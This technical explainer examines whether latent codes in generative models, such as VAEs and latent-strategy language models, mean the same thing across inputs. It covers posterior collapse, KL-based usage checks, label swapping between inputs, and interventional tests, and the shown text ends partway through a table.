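# Measuring whether a latent code means the same thing across inputs

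## What does it mean for a latent code to keep its meaning?

A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images or video. Some generative models condition each output on a latent code, written z, which is the value of a variable that does not appear in the training data and acquires its role only during training. Designers add this variable hoping it will determine a high-level feature of the output, such as the topic of a paragraph, the motion in a video clip or the method used to solve a mathematics problem, before the model generates the details.

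An ordinary language model has no such variable. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on those before it. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) illustrates the difference with a model that generates film reviews. An ordinary model can learn to write both positive and negative reviews, but the sentiment emerges from the words already generated rather than from an explicit choice. A yes-or-no latent variable can set the sentiment at the start. Such a variable can also make the probabilities much simpler. Suppose a hidden coin flip sets a whole string to ones or zeros, and noise then flips each symbol with a small probability ε. Given the result of the coin flip, each symbol matches it with probability 1 − ε, whatever came before. If the result is unknown, the probability of the next symbol depends on the count of ones and zeros so far.

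Models of this kind, usually called variational autoencoders (VAEs), have up to three parts. The generator produces an output y from an input x and a code z. The encoder infers a code from an output, with or without the input. The router proposes codes from the input alone. During training, the encoder draws a code for each example, and the generator reconstructs the output from the input and that code. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for codes unlike those the router, or some fixed distribution, would produce. Without the penalty, the encoder could copy the entire output into the code, and the generator would be useless without the encoder. After training, the encoder is no longer needed, because the router draws a code and the generator uses it with the input to produce an output.

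A latent code can be discrete, with a value from a fixed list, or continuous, a point in a space, and neither format guarantees that a value will mean the same thing twice. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, give a language model a continuous code of 64 numbers, so "the same code" there means the same point or, more loosely, the same region. Fleuret attaches a discrete code with 65,536 possible values to every token and, instead of learning a router, draws the values uniformly at random during generation. The vector-quantised VAE, described in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Discrete codes are easier to list and label but harder to train, because gradient methods need small changes and a jump from one value to another has no slope. Drolet,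 Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search* that training therefore typically relies on approximate or very noisy gradients.

### One sum, three procedures

Take the job of adding four integers between 0 and 9, a task from Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark. For the input 3, 7, 2, 8 a model can write out any of these solutions:

- left to right: 3+7=10, 10+2=12, 12+8=20
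- right to left: 8+2=10, 10+7=17, 17+3=20
- in pairs: 3+7=10, 2+8=10, 10+10=20

The answer is 20 whichever procedure is used, so only the working shows which one it was. Left-to-right and pairwise solutions even share the same first step and differ only from the second. A useful code would select which procedure is used.

Altabaa and Lafferty define a strategy as a high-level, reusable attribute of the written solution, meaning the broad procedure rather than incidental wording, formatting or token-level variation. Adding in pairs is reusable because it applies to any four numbers, unlike "begin with 3+7", which applies to very few lists.

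They then ask two things of the code. The first is within-input separation, meaning that different codes should produce different procedures for the same list (3, 7, 2, 8). The second is cross-input consistency, meaning that a given code should produce the same procedure for every list. A code with separation alone is like dish number 4 on restaurant menus, which is a definite dish on each menu but a different one in each restaurant. Dialogue researchers met the same problem earlier. *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation* (Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, 2018) required the meaning of a latent action to be independent of the conversation around it.

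### Counting what a code carries

Three quantities from information theory recur in the tests of these properties.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to determine a value. Two equally likely procedures have an entropy of 1 bit, and three have log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty about the strategy S that remains after seeing the code Z.

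Mutual information is how much knowing the code Z reduces uncertainty about the procedure S: I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z). Suppose the three procedures are equally likely, so H(S) is 1.585 bits, and a two-valued code uses one value for pairwise addition and the other for both sequential procedures. The first value identifies the procedure, so no uncertainty remains. The second value occurs two-thirds of the time and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(S|Z) is 0.667 bits and the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

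The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from a reference distribution. In symbols, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log₂ [q(z)/p(z)]. If the router gives two codes equal odds and the encoder, after reading a particular solution, puts 90% on one of them, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. It rises to 1 bit if the encoder is certain and falls to zero if the encoder also stays at even odds. The penalty in the training loss is a divergence of exactly this kind. Zhao and colleagues show what it costs for a model whose reference distribution is fixed: averaged over the data, the penalty equals the mutual information between code and data plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the reference. Training therefore charges the code for every bit it carries. (Many papers count in nats, with 0.693 nats to the bit.)

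### Three ways to fail

The table shows a code with two values, A and B, on two lists. "Any" means the model picks among the procedures regardless of the code.

| Code | 3, 7, 2, 8 | 5, 1, 4, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | A: left to right; B: in pairs | A: left to right; B: in pairs |
| Ignored | A: any; B: any | A: any; B: any |
| Surface detail | A: any, with spaces; B: any, without | A: any, with spaces; B: any, without |
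| Relabelled | A: left to right; B: in pairs | A: in pairs; B: left to right |

In posterior collapse, the generator ignores the code. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, observed that when the code holds no useful information, their sentence VAE is effectively a plain language model. The penalty on information in the code explains much of this, since a strong generator can predict text well enough without incurring it. Zhao and colleagues found no mutual information between code and sentence when they trained a discrete sentence VAE in the standard way. The problem is more severe for Altabaa and Lafferty, who start from a language model that already produces the right mixture of procedures. The generator can reproduce that mixture under every value of z from the start. This solution gets the best possible score under the standard objective,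 which depends only on whether the outputs, averaged over codes, have the right distribution.

A common remedy, "free bits", removes the penalty on information in the code up to a threshold. This lets information into the code but doesn't control which information. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, compared the error of several text VAEs at each word position with that of a language model of the same size and no code. The improvement was concentrated at the first few words and near the end, where the error fell by around half with a threshold of 8 nats. The codes had stored opening words and sentence length. When Bosc and Vincent rebuilt sentences from the codes, they recovered the first word two to five times as often as with an ideal code that held only the sentence's topic or sentiment label.

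Those were small recurrent networks, which Transformers have since replaced in language modelling, but much still depended on the allowance in Fleuret's small Transformer. He trained it on strings of 64 underscores in which one letter, named in the prompt, appears eight times in a row at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered over the string as noise. He then generated groups of strings, each group sharing one draw of the code. With 1/64 of a bit per token, the code had no visible effect. At 1/8 of a bit it fixed the position of the letters, and at 1 bit it fixed the noise as well. At 8 bits it held the whole string, and generation broke down. Each model received only one prompt letter, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a code would put the letters in the same place under another prompt.

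Altabaa and Lafferty note that if the training objective has no preference for simple generators, a latent code will record a length bucket or a formatting marker instead of the strategy whenever that detail carries more information about the output. Suppose the solutions to the addition problems come in four equally likely layouts. The layout carries 2 bits of information and the procedure only 1.585, so a four-valued code chosen purely for information does better to record the layout. Such a code may keep the same meaning from one list to the next, even though it doesn't record the intended procedure.

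A relabelled code passes every check that looks at one input at a time, because A and B still produce different procedures on each list, even though which value goes with which procedure depends on the list. Altabaa and Lafferty call it weak recovery when each input has some one-to-one matching between codes and strategies, and strong recovery when a single matching serves all inputs. They found something similar to relabelling when they trained one model on six families of tasks, including sorting and finding paths on a grid. The same regions of the code space carried different strategies in different families. A linear classifier could not separate the pooled strategies from the code alone, but it could when also given the identity of the task. It seems harsh to call that a defect, because left-to-right addition has no obvious counterpart in sorting, but the same behaviour between two lists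 of four integers would be a defect.

### Same code, same meaning, and the reverse

A code can match a strategy in two senses. "Same code, same meaning" requires each code value to produce only one strategy wherever it occurs, or H(S|Z) = 0. "Same meaning, same code" requires each strategy to occur with only one code value, or H(Z|S) = 0. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007), which scores clusters against known classes, treats the corresponding properties as separate goals. Homogeneity means that each cluster contains members of only one class, and completeness means that all members of a class are in one cluster.

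Suppose a code has four values: 1 for left to right, 2 for right to left, and both 3 and 4 for pairs. This code keeps its meaning in full, because its value identifies the procedure with certainty on any list. Values 3 and 4 are synonyms, so you can't tell from a pairwise solution which one was used. If they are equally common and the three procedures are equally likely, H(Z|S) is a third of a bit. The two-valued code from the mutual-information example has the opposite fault, since each procedure always goes with the same value, but one value covers two procedures.

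We should expect synonyms in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained their codes towards a uniform distribution, which spreads a frequent class over several values, so they scored only homogeneity. Altabaa and Lafferty's strict distance from strong recovery, H(Z|S) + H(S|Z), increases both when a code has synonyms and when a value has more than one meaning. The four-valued code would therefore be a third of a bit from perfect even though none of its values changes meaning. H(S|Z) is the relevant quantity for stable meaning. Completeness matters to someone who wants to rule out pairwise addition, because they have to block both value 3 and value 4.

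### A code with swapped labels

Relabelling can be measured in a small example with two strategies, left to right (L) and in pairs (P), that are equally likely on every list. The code has two values, A and B, also equally likely on every list. On most lists, A produces L and B produces P. On a share e of the lists, A produces P and B produces L instead. The generator can switch like this because it sees the list as well as the code.

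For any single list, the code fully determines the strategy, whatever the value of e. Across lists, A produces L with probability 1 − e. The code is stable at e = 0 and also at e = 1, because a swap on every list only changes the names, which were arbitrary. The worst case is e = 0.5, where a person who sees A but not the list can only guess the strategy.

People usually work out what a code means by reading some outputs that share a value and naming that value. Suppose e is 0.2, and someone reads five solutions produced under A, each for a different list picked at random. The chance that all five show left-to-right addition is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. When that happens, the reader writes down "A means left to right", and the label is wrong on one new list in five. Five solutions to the same list would always agree, so they couldn't reveal this error. The error matters more once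 somebody acts on the label. Altabaa and Lafferty suggest that control over strategies might one day be used to permit or exclude particular lines of reasoning. A person who blocked A to exclude left-to-right addition would leave the model with only left-to-right addition on the swapped lists.

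## Can a code predict the output well and still change its meaning?

A code with swapped labels determines the procedure on every single list, so it helps to predict a written solution exactly as much as a stable code does. The standard measure of that help is the conditional mutual information

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z),

the average drop in uncertainty about the output Y when someone who already knows the input X also learns the code Z. This is the code's predictive usefulness. In the addition task with a fixed layout, the list leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the solution, all of it about which of the three procedures the model will use. A code that fixes the procedure removes all 1.585 bits. A code that records only whether the first number is even removes none, because the list already shows that.

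### Checking whether a code is in use

Nobody can compute I(Y;Z|X) exactly for a large model, so developers rely on substitutes. The cheapest is the KL term in the training loss, which compares the encoder's codes q(z|x,y) with the router's codes r(z|x). Write q(z|x) for the encoder's codes averaged over all the outputs that x might produce. Then

log [q(z|x,y) / r(z|x)] = log [q(z|x,y) / q(z|x)] + log [q(z|x) / r(z|x)].

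Averaged over the data, the first term on the right is I(Y;Z|X). The other is a router gap, the divergence between the codes the encoder uses for an input and the codes the router proposes for it. Neither average can be negative, so a KL of zero proves that the code carries no information about the output beyond what the input provides. A large KL, however, may come mostly from a poor router.

A VAE's KL term often exceeds the information its code carries about the data. A code can carry at most log N nats about N examples, since that is enough to identify each one. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, examined 240 trained VAEs. In 66 of them, the KL term exceeded this ceiling by more than 0.69 nats, so at least that much of it was not information about the data. Some papers still treat the KL term as a direct measure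 of how much a model uses its code. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) takes a KL that levels off above zero as a sign of "sustained latent usage", although it also perturbs the codes and reports that the predicted motion changes, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

The KL term also doesn't show whether the generator uses the code, because it depends only on the encoder and the router. If the encoder records the procedure perfectly, the KL is at least 1.585 bits even when the generator ignores the code. *RST* (2026) separates what the encoder records from what the generator uses in VAEs, and proposes swapping part of the code between examples to see whether the reconstruction changes to match.

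Shuffling codes is the usual way to test whether the generator uses them. The tester replaces the code with one inferred from a different output and records how much the loss rises. If the generator ignores the code, the loss doesn't change. In a conditional model, the replacement should come from another solution to the same list. Training may never have paired this list with a code from a different list, and the unfamiliar pairing alone could raise the loss.

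The rise in loss from shuffling codes can overstate how much information the code carries. Suppose two procedures are equally likely and the code indicates the right one 90% of the time. The average loss is 0.47 bits with the proper code, 1.74 bits with a shuffled code, and 1 bit for a generator trained without codes. The code carries 0.53 bits, the difference between the loss without codes and the loss with the proper code. Shuffling raises the loss by more than that, 1.27 bits, because a wrong code misleads the generator.

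*The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) applied a check of this kind to Action Chunking Transformers (ACT), a widely used method for teaching robots manipulation from demonstrations. During training, ACT's encoder compresses a sequence of 100 demonstrated actions into a code of 32 numbers, which should capture differences between demonstrations. The generator predicts the actions from that code, the camera images and the robot's joint positions. When the robot runs, the code is always zero. Kang kept the trained generator fixed and compared its reconstruction error using the encoder's code with that using a zero code. On ACT's benchmark tasks, the encoder's code helped little at every nonzero penalty weight Kang tried. The same probes detected a useful code on a different task, pushing an object across a plane, at a weight below ACT's default.

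The robot's success rate would have been a poor guide. The original ACT paper reported that removing the encoder cut mean success on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. Kang repeated the comparison with the original source code and images over ten pairs of training runs, and found that success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). These runs did not reproduce the large drop, though a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

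### Why generators stop using the code

In posterior collapse, the distribution over codes after seeing the output, called the posterior, is the same as the distribution before. This happens partly because of the order in which a network learns. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* describes how the codes are at first too noisy to help the generator, so it learns to predict each word from the words before it. Once it relies on those words, hardly any training signal reaches the encoder, and the KL term stays at zero. The paper's remedies were to raise the KL weight gradually from zero and to blank out some of the preceding words. With these changes, the VAE's test loss on a standard collection of sentences was 101, of which the KL term made up 2, against 100 for a plain language model. The code was more useful when the generator saw no preceding words at all. The KL term then rose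 to 15, and the VAE's loss was 125, against 135 for a language model with the same restriction.

The strength of the generator also matters in simpler models. For deep VAEs with Gaussian noise, *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives that collapse occurs when the noise variance assumed by the generator exceeds the variance of the data along its most variable direction. Beyond that point, the generator can attribute to noise everything the code might explain.

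Better optimisation would not remove the problem, because the standard objective is satisfied without a useful code. For one example the loss equals

−log p(y|x) + KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y)),

where p(y|x) is the model's output probability averaged over codes, and p(z|x,y) is the posterior that the router and generator imply. If the generator ignores the code, the encoder can match that posterior by copying the router, and the second term vanishes. The first term is as low as it can go whenever the averaged outputs have the right distribution.

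In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) trained a model flexible enough to reproduce its data with or without a code. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the standard VAE objective with its sign reversed.) They generated the data by adding noise to a hidden two-valued variable with odds of 70 to 30, so that the data carried 0.5 nats about the variable. Standard training gave a KL term of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a KL of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999, and its codes formed two clusters holding about 70% and 30% of the probability. Both versions reproduced the data distribution, and dozens of random restarts gave essentially the same result.

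A generator trained from scratch starts as a bad predictor, so a code can lower its loss early on. Altabaa and Lafferty use a pretrained generator, which already predicts well, so the code doesn't have this early benefit. The generator receives the code as one extra pseudo-token that later tokens can attend to, and it only has to learn to ignore that token. In their runs with the standard objective, the model kept producing valid solutions while the KL term fell from its initial value.

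### What the training objective rewards

Altabaa and Lafferty analyse a more general loss with a weight β on the KL term and a penalty λC(r,g) on complicated routers and generators:

L = E[−log g(Y|X,Z)] + β · E[KL(q ‖ r)] + λC(r,g).

Nobody adds C to the loss as a formula. It stands for whatever in the architecture and the training process favours simple solutions.

For a given input and code, the average reconstruction loss is the uncertainty that truly remains about the output plus a penalty for any error in the generator's probabilities. Averaged over the data, this is H(Y|X,Z) plus a generator gap, and H(Y|X,Z) equals H(Y|X) − I(Y;Z|X). The KL term, as shown above, equals I(Y;Z|X) plus the router gap. Adding the pieces gives

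L = H(Y|X) − (1 − β) · I(Y;Z|X) + generator gap + β · router gap + λC(r,g).

The data determine H(Y|X), so information in the code lowers the loss only if β is below 1. With β = 0.1, a code that specifies the procedure in the addition task lowers the loss by 0.9 × 1.585, or 1.43 bits. With β = 1, the code lowers the reconstruction term and raises the KL term by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. With β = 2, the code raises the loss by 1.585 bits. These results assume that the generator uses the code. If it ignores the code, the generator gap equals I(Y;Z|X) and cancels the reduction in the reconstruction term.

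The threshold of 1 applies only when the reconstruction loss is a log-probability. ACT's default weight is 10, but its reconstruction loss is the mean absolute error over the 1,400 numbers in an action sequence, which is about 0.09 in Kang's trained models. Minimising absolute error means assuming Laplace noise, a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak. If each number has independent noise with a scale of 0.09, the equivalent weight is 10 × 1,400 / 0.09, or about 156,000. Errors in neighbouring actions are surely correlated, but even if all 1,400 errors were identical, the equivalent weight would be 111. Both weights are far above 1, so collapse is unsurprising.

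A low weight doesn't guarantee a good code either. Altabaa and Lafferty tried weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on models trained from random initialization, and the standard loss recovered the strategies poorly at all three weights. The strategy S does not appear in the decomposition, so information alone could never be enough to recover it.

### Weak and strong recovery

To bring the strategy in, Altabaa and Lafferty assume that anyone with the input and the finished solution can tell which strategy the solution follows. Weak recovery then means that Z = π_x(S), where the one-to-one renaming π_x may differ between inputs, and strong recovery means that a single renaming π serves them all. The distance from strong recovery, d_s, has a counterpart for weak recovery, d_w, that holds the input fixed:

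d_w = H(Z|X,S) + H(S|X,Z)

d_s = H(Z|S) + H(S|Z).

A conditional entropy is zero exactly when the known quantities determine the unknown one. So d_w is zero when code and strategy determine each other on every input, and d_s is zero when they determine each other even when the input is unknown. Knowing the input never increases average uncertainty, so d_w is at most d_s, and strong recovery implies weak recovery.

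Altabaa and Lafferty define these distances for the codes that the encoder assigns to finished solutions. When a user generates new solutions, the codes come from the router instead, and they can behave differently from the encoder's codes. Hayashi measured something similar on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He divided a VAE's code space into labelled regions twice, first using the encoder's statistics and then using the generator's outputs. The two labels agreed on 77.0% of codes drawn from the encoder but on only 52.5% of codes drawn from the fixed distribution used for generation. A low d_s on encoded data therefore doesn't guarantee a low d_s on generated data unless the router gap is small.

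### Relabelling leaves the usage checks unchanged

Take any code Z, choose a renaming π_x for each input, and define a new code Z′ = π_X(Z). Once the input is known, Z and Z′ determine each other, so they leave the same uncertainty about the output:

H(Y|X,Z′) = H(Y|X,Z), and hence I(Y;Z′|X) = I(Y;Z|X).

Both parts of d_w also hold the input fixed, so d_w stays the same. The two parts of d_s let the input vary, so d_s can change. If the original code was the strategy itself, d_s starts at zero and rises above zero unless one common renaming agrees with every π_x on the strategies that occur.

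The router and generator can adjust to the renaming. The new router proposes π_x(z) wherever the old one proposed z, and the new generator undoes the renaming before it writes the solution. Every example then has the same reconstruction loss and KL term as before, and shuffling codes between solutions to the same list raises the loss by the same amount. These checks therefore can't distinguish the two models, even with unlimited data.

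When the code swaps its two labels on a share e of the lists, knowing the code leaves h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits of uncertainty about the strategy. Knowing the strategy leaves the same uncertainty about the code, so d_s = 2h(e). The table gives the values in bits for a fixed layout, so only the procedure varies in the output.

| Share of lists swapped | Predictive usefulness | d_w | Information between code and strategy, all lists pooled | d_s |
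|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping a tenth of the lists is enough to destroy almost half of the pooled information.

Hayashi proves a related result for the two labellings of one code space. In a K-by-K grid, the row is the label a code receives when the encoder writes it, and the column is the label it receives when the generator side reads it. One VAE places its data in the diagonal cells, where the labels match. A second VAE places the same data in cells off the diagonal, one in each row and column. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, have the same loss on every example, use each label equally often and generate the same distribution of data, even though the labels never match in the second VAE. Hayashi's remedy is to record the full table of written against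 read labels. A fixed renaming of the columns would make the second VAE's labels match, but no fixed renaming can repair a code that swaps on a tenth of the lists.

*Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) recommends using artificial tables with permuted labels to unit-test software that compares an encoder's codes with a decoder's. Any proposed measure of stable meaning could be tested similarly, by building a code with a known share of swapped lists and checking whether the score falls.

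### How much of the meaning depends on the input

When a code value occurs with several strategies, relabelling is only one possible explanation. The generator may also follow the code unreliably. The uncertainty splits accordingly:

H(S|Z) = H(S|X,Z) + I(S;X|Z).

H(S|X,Z) is the uncertainty about the strategy that remains when both the list and the code are known, so it measures unreliability. I(S;X|Z) is how much the list reveals about the strategy once the code is known, and it is zero exactly when the list makes no difference to what the code means. If a code's labels are swapped on a fifth of the lists, H(S|Z) is 0.72 bits, all of it from I(S;X|Z). If the labels are fixed but the generator departs from the code at random on a fifth of all solutions, H(S|Z) is also 0.72 bits, but all of it comes from H(S|X,Z). Counting strategies per code value over all lists would give the same table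 in both cases.

Distinguishing random disobedience from relabelling requires several solutions for the same list and code. There are 10,000 ordered lists of four digits, so most lists in a randomly drawn test set will appear only once. With one solution per list and code, the estimated H(S|X,Z) is always zero, so random disobedience looks like relabelling.

There is a useful link to the quantities that people more often report. The total information that the list and the code together give about the strategy can be counted in either order:

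I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z).

If the strategy is independent of the input, I(S;X) is zero, and therefore

I(S;Z|X) − I(S;Z) = I(S;X|Z).

The part of a code's meaning that depends on the input is the information the code carries on single inputs minus the information that remains when all inputs are pooled. With a tenth of the lists swapped, that is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

Strategy and problem are independent by design within each task family of Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark, where every problem has the same odds of each strategy. Elsewhere they are often dependent. Suppose a model adds left to right 90% of the time on half of the lists and 10% of the time on the other half, and otherwise uses pairwise addition. A perfectly stable code then has I(S;Z|X) = 0.47 bits and I(S;Z) = 1 bit, so subtracting the second from the first gives −0.53 bits. I(S;X|Z) is correctly zero, so it is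 the safer quantity to estimate.

### Surface details and simple generators

Suppose that every solution ends with zero, one, two or three lines that check the answer, and that each number is equally likely regardless of the list and the procedure. The length of the solution then carries more information than the procedure, as the four equally likely layouts did in the earlier example. If the code has four values and β is 0.1, recording the length lowers the loss by 1.80 bits and recording the procedure lowers it by 1.43. The procedure code has the lower total loss only if the remaining terms of the objective (the two gaps and the complexity penalty) add up to at least 0.37 bits more for the length code.

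Altabaa and Lafferty hope that the code will store strategies, because a generator can reuse the same procedure on many inputs. That seems optimistic when the code could store length instead, since "add two checking lines" is as reusable as "add in pairs" and probably simpler to carry out. In Bosc and Vincent's experiments, sentence VAEs stored opening words and length, which suggests that codes often favor surface details. A code with at least twelve values could store both procedure and length. It would still identify the procedure, but each procedure would have four synonymous values.

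Altabaa and Lafferty's training method gives extra weight to tokens that are hard for the base model to predict, on the grounds that strategies tend to diverge there. Left-to-right and pairwise addition diverge at such a token, at the start of the second step, but the choice of whether to add a checking line also occurs at a hard-to-predict token. Their benchmark cannot show which of these two differences a code would capture, because the problem and strategy together determine the whole solution in its training examples, so no surface detail varies independently.

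A stable code and a relabelled one have the same I(Y;Z|X), so the loss is lower for the stable code only if its gaps and complexity add up to less. When the available routers and generators can fit both codes exactly, both gaps are zero and the losses can differ only in the complexity term.

That preference for simplicity protects well against haphazard relabelling but much less against relabelling tied to an obvious feature of the input. A generator that swaps labels on an arbitrary half of the 10,000 lists needs roughly 10,000 bits to store which ones, and swapping an arbitrary tenth still takes about 4,700. A generator that swaps whenever the first number is odd needs only one short rule, although it also affects half of the lists and has the worst possible d_s of 2 bits. The relabelling that Altabaa and Lafferty found between task families fits this pattern, since the family is about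 the easiest feature of a problem to recognise.

C is also a theoretical stand-in with no agreed formula, and Altabaa and Lafferty say they have not formally connected their analysis to how networks actually learn. Lowering the weight λ makes the best router and generator for a given code reproduce the base model more exactly, but it also weakens the pressure towards shared labels.

### Hiding the input from the encoder

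An encoder needs the list as input to determine whether to swap the labels, so one might try to prevent relabelling by showing it only the output.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) used an encoder of this kind for images. It builds on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN adds a latent code to the noise and an auxiliary network Q that estimates the code from the finished image. Training rewards the generator when Q estimates the code well. The reward is the average of log Q(code | image) plus the entropy of the code, and it can never exceed the mutual information between code and image. On MNIST, with a code of ten equally likely values, the reward quickly reached its maximum of 2.30 nats. In an ordinary GAN, without this reward, the images carried little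 information about the code. When Chen and colleagues matched each code value to one digit, Q classified real digits with 5% error.

InfoGAN has no separate input, but its noise plays a similar role because it determines everything about the image that the code doesn't. The reward did not require each code value to produce a single digit. One value could produce upright 7s and slanted 1s, while another produced slanted 7s and upright 1s. The digit and slant together would still identify the code, so the mutual information would still be at its maximum. Something else must have made each code value produce the same digit across different noise, most likely the tendency of image networks to learn simple mappings. MNIST is also an easy case because its ten digits have well-separated shapes.

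In the addition task, hiding the input from the encoder works only if the output doesn't reveal the list. If the output were just the name of the procedure, an encoder that saw only the output could not tell which lists are swapped. With a tenth of the lists swapped, the output would carry only 0.53 bits about the code instead of 1. The 0.47 bits lost equal I(S;X|Z), so a reward for recovering the code would penalise relabelling by the right amount. But a real solution such as "3+7=10, 10+2=12, 12+8=20" contains the list, so the encoder can read the numbers, apply whatever rule governs the swap and recover the code perfectly, whatever share of the lists is swapped.

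Most outputs reveal a lot about their inputs. ACT's encoder receives no camera images, but a demonstrated movement that ends with the gripper closing on a cube shows where the cube was. For addition, a designer could replace the numbers with placeholders before the encoder reads the solution, which would keep the order of the steps. In an essay or a proof, it is much less clear which words belong to the problem and which to the strategy.

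## What does changing the code show that prediction cannot?

Researchers often test what a code contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the strategy from the code. If a probe identifies the addition procedure with perfect accuracy, this shows that the encoder recorded the procedure but, like the KL term, it doesn't show that the generator uses it. For example, a two-number code might store the procedure in the first number and the layout in the second, while the generator uses only the second. The probe would still be right every time, but changing the first number would not change the output.

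A code that the router proposes before any output exists can also mislead, because it can predict the procedure without affecting it. Suppose a model adds left to right when the first number is odd and in pairs when it is even, and the generator ignores the code. If the router proposes A for lists that start with an odd number and B for the rest, every solution under A is left to right and every solution under B is in pairs. H(S|Z) is then zero, the value for a perfectly stable code, but only because the code and the procedure both depend on the list. Setting the code to B on the list 3, 7, 2, 8 still produces left-to-right addition, because 3 is odd.

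An intervention removes this kind of agreement because the tester chooses the code without regard to the list. Any remaining relation between code and procedure must come from the generator. Statisticians write p(S | Z = A) for the distribution of strategies when A happens to occur and p(S | do(Z = A)) for the distribution when someone sets the code to A. In the example, left-to-right addition has probability 1 under the first and 1/2 under the second. The formulas for H(S|Z) and I(S;X|Z) stay the same, but to learn about the generator, the tester should estimate them from solutions written under randomly assigned codes.

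*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a probe's accuracy in detecting information in a language model does not necessarily reflect how much that information affects the model's behaviour.

### Removing, shuffling, sweeping and setting

Ablating a code means removing it, usually by replacing it with zeros or with the average code. If the output changes, the generator depended on the code for something, but the change doesn't show what. A small change is hard to interpret because the generator may be able to produce the same output without the code. The result also depends on the replacement. If A is −1 and B is +1, their average is 0, a value the generator never received in training.

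Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, compared reading and removing hidden vectors in language models that reason through a series of them instead of written steps. The model computes these vectors from the question instead of having a router draw them as codes, but the same tests apply. A linear map could largely recover the hidden states of written reasoning steps from the vectors. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Removing all but the first changed 8.7%, two percentage points fewer. Chang and colleagues call the early vectors critical, which seems too strong because the model gives the same answer about nine times in ten without any of the vectors.

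When Chang and colleagues moved a whole series of vectors from one problem to another, only 2.5% of answers changed. A targeted edit, which nudged an early vector in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer, changed 24.1%. This shows that the output is sensitive to the vector, but because the edit used the correct answer to find its direction, almost any input that affects the output could produce this result, whatever its ordinary values mean.

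Shuffling codes between real outputs is safer than substituting zeros, because the generator has already processed every replacement value. But a rise in the loss doesn't show what the code means, since shuffling a code for spacing can raise the loss as much as shuffling a code for procedures.

A tester sweeps a continuous code by changing one of its numbers in small steps while keeping everything else fixed. This can reveal gradual effects that a comparison of two values would miss. But a single sweep shows the effect for only one input and one setting of the other numbers, and an attractive example may not be typical. Sweeping is meaningless for an unordered discrete code, since value 4 is no closer to value 3 than to value 900.

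Setting the code to a chosen value is the most informative of the four interventions if the tester identifies the strategy from the output instead of recording only the loss. Setting the code to A and then to B on one list tests within-input separation, and setting it to A on many lists tests cross-input consistency. A related test takes a code inferred from one problem and reuses it on another. The table shows how the four kinds of code from the addition example would respond.

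| Code | Loss after removal or shuffling | A and B on one list | A on many lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Rises | Different procedures | One procedure |
| Ignored | Unchanged | Same mixture | Same mixture |
| Surface detail | Rises | Same mixture | Same mixture |
| Relabelled | Rises | Different procedures | Procedure depends on the list |

Only the last column distinguishes the stable code from the relabelled one. A test of two code values on 200 lists needs 2,000 solutions if each combination of value and list gets five, so that relabelling can be distinguished from random failures to follow the code.

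### Holding one part fixed and redrawing the rest

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of test into two definitions. In its example, a generator makes pictures of objects that vary in size, shape and colour, and one part of the code is supposed to control size. Generator consistency means that the size stays the same when that part is fixed and the rest of the code changes. Generator restrictiveness means that changing only that part changes nothing except the size.

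Write a for the part of the code under test, b for the rest, and g(a, b) for the output. The definitions need an oracle, a perfect measuring device that reads properties from the output. Let s be its reading of the target property and u its reading of everything else. For consistency, draw a once, then draw b and b′ independently given a, and require

E ‖s(g(a, b)) − s(g(a, b′))‖² = 0.

For restrictiveness, draw b once, then draw a and a′ independently given b, and require

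E ‖u(g(a, b)) − u(g(a′, b))‖² = 0.

The expectation E averages over all such draws, so a value of zero means the reading essentially never changes. Shu and colleagues say that a disentangles the target property when both conditions hold.

Two small generators show that neither condition implies the other. Each takes a two-part code (a, b), where a and b are each 0 or 1, and writes a solution to an addition problem, with or without spaces. The target property is the procedure the solution uses.

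| a, b | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Left to right, spaces | Left to right, spaces |
| 0, 1 | Left to right, no spaces | In pairs, no spaces |
| 1, 0 | In pairs, no spaces | In pairs, spaces |
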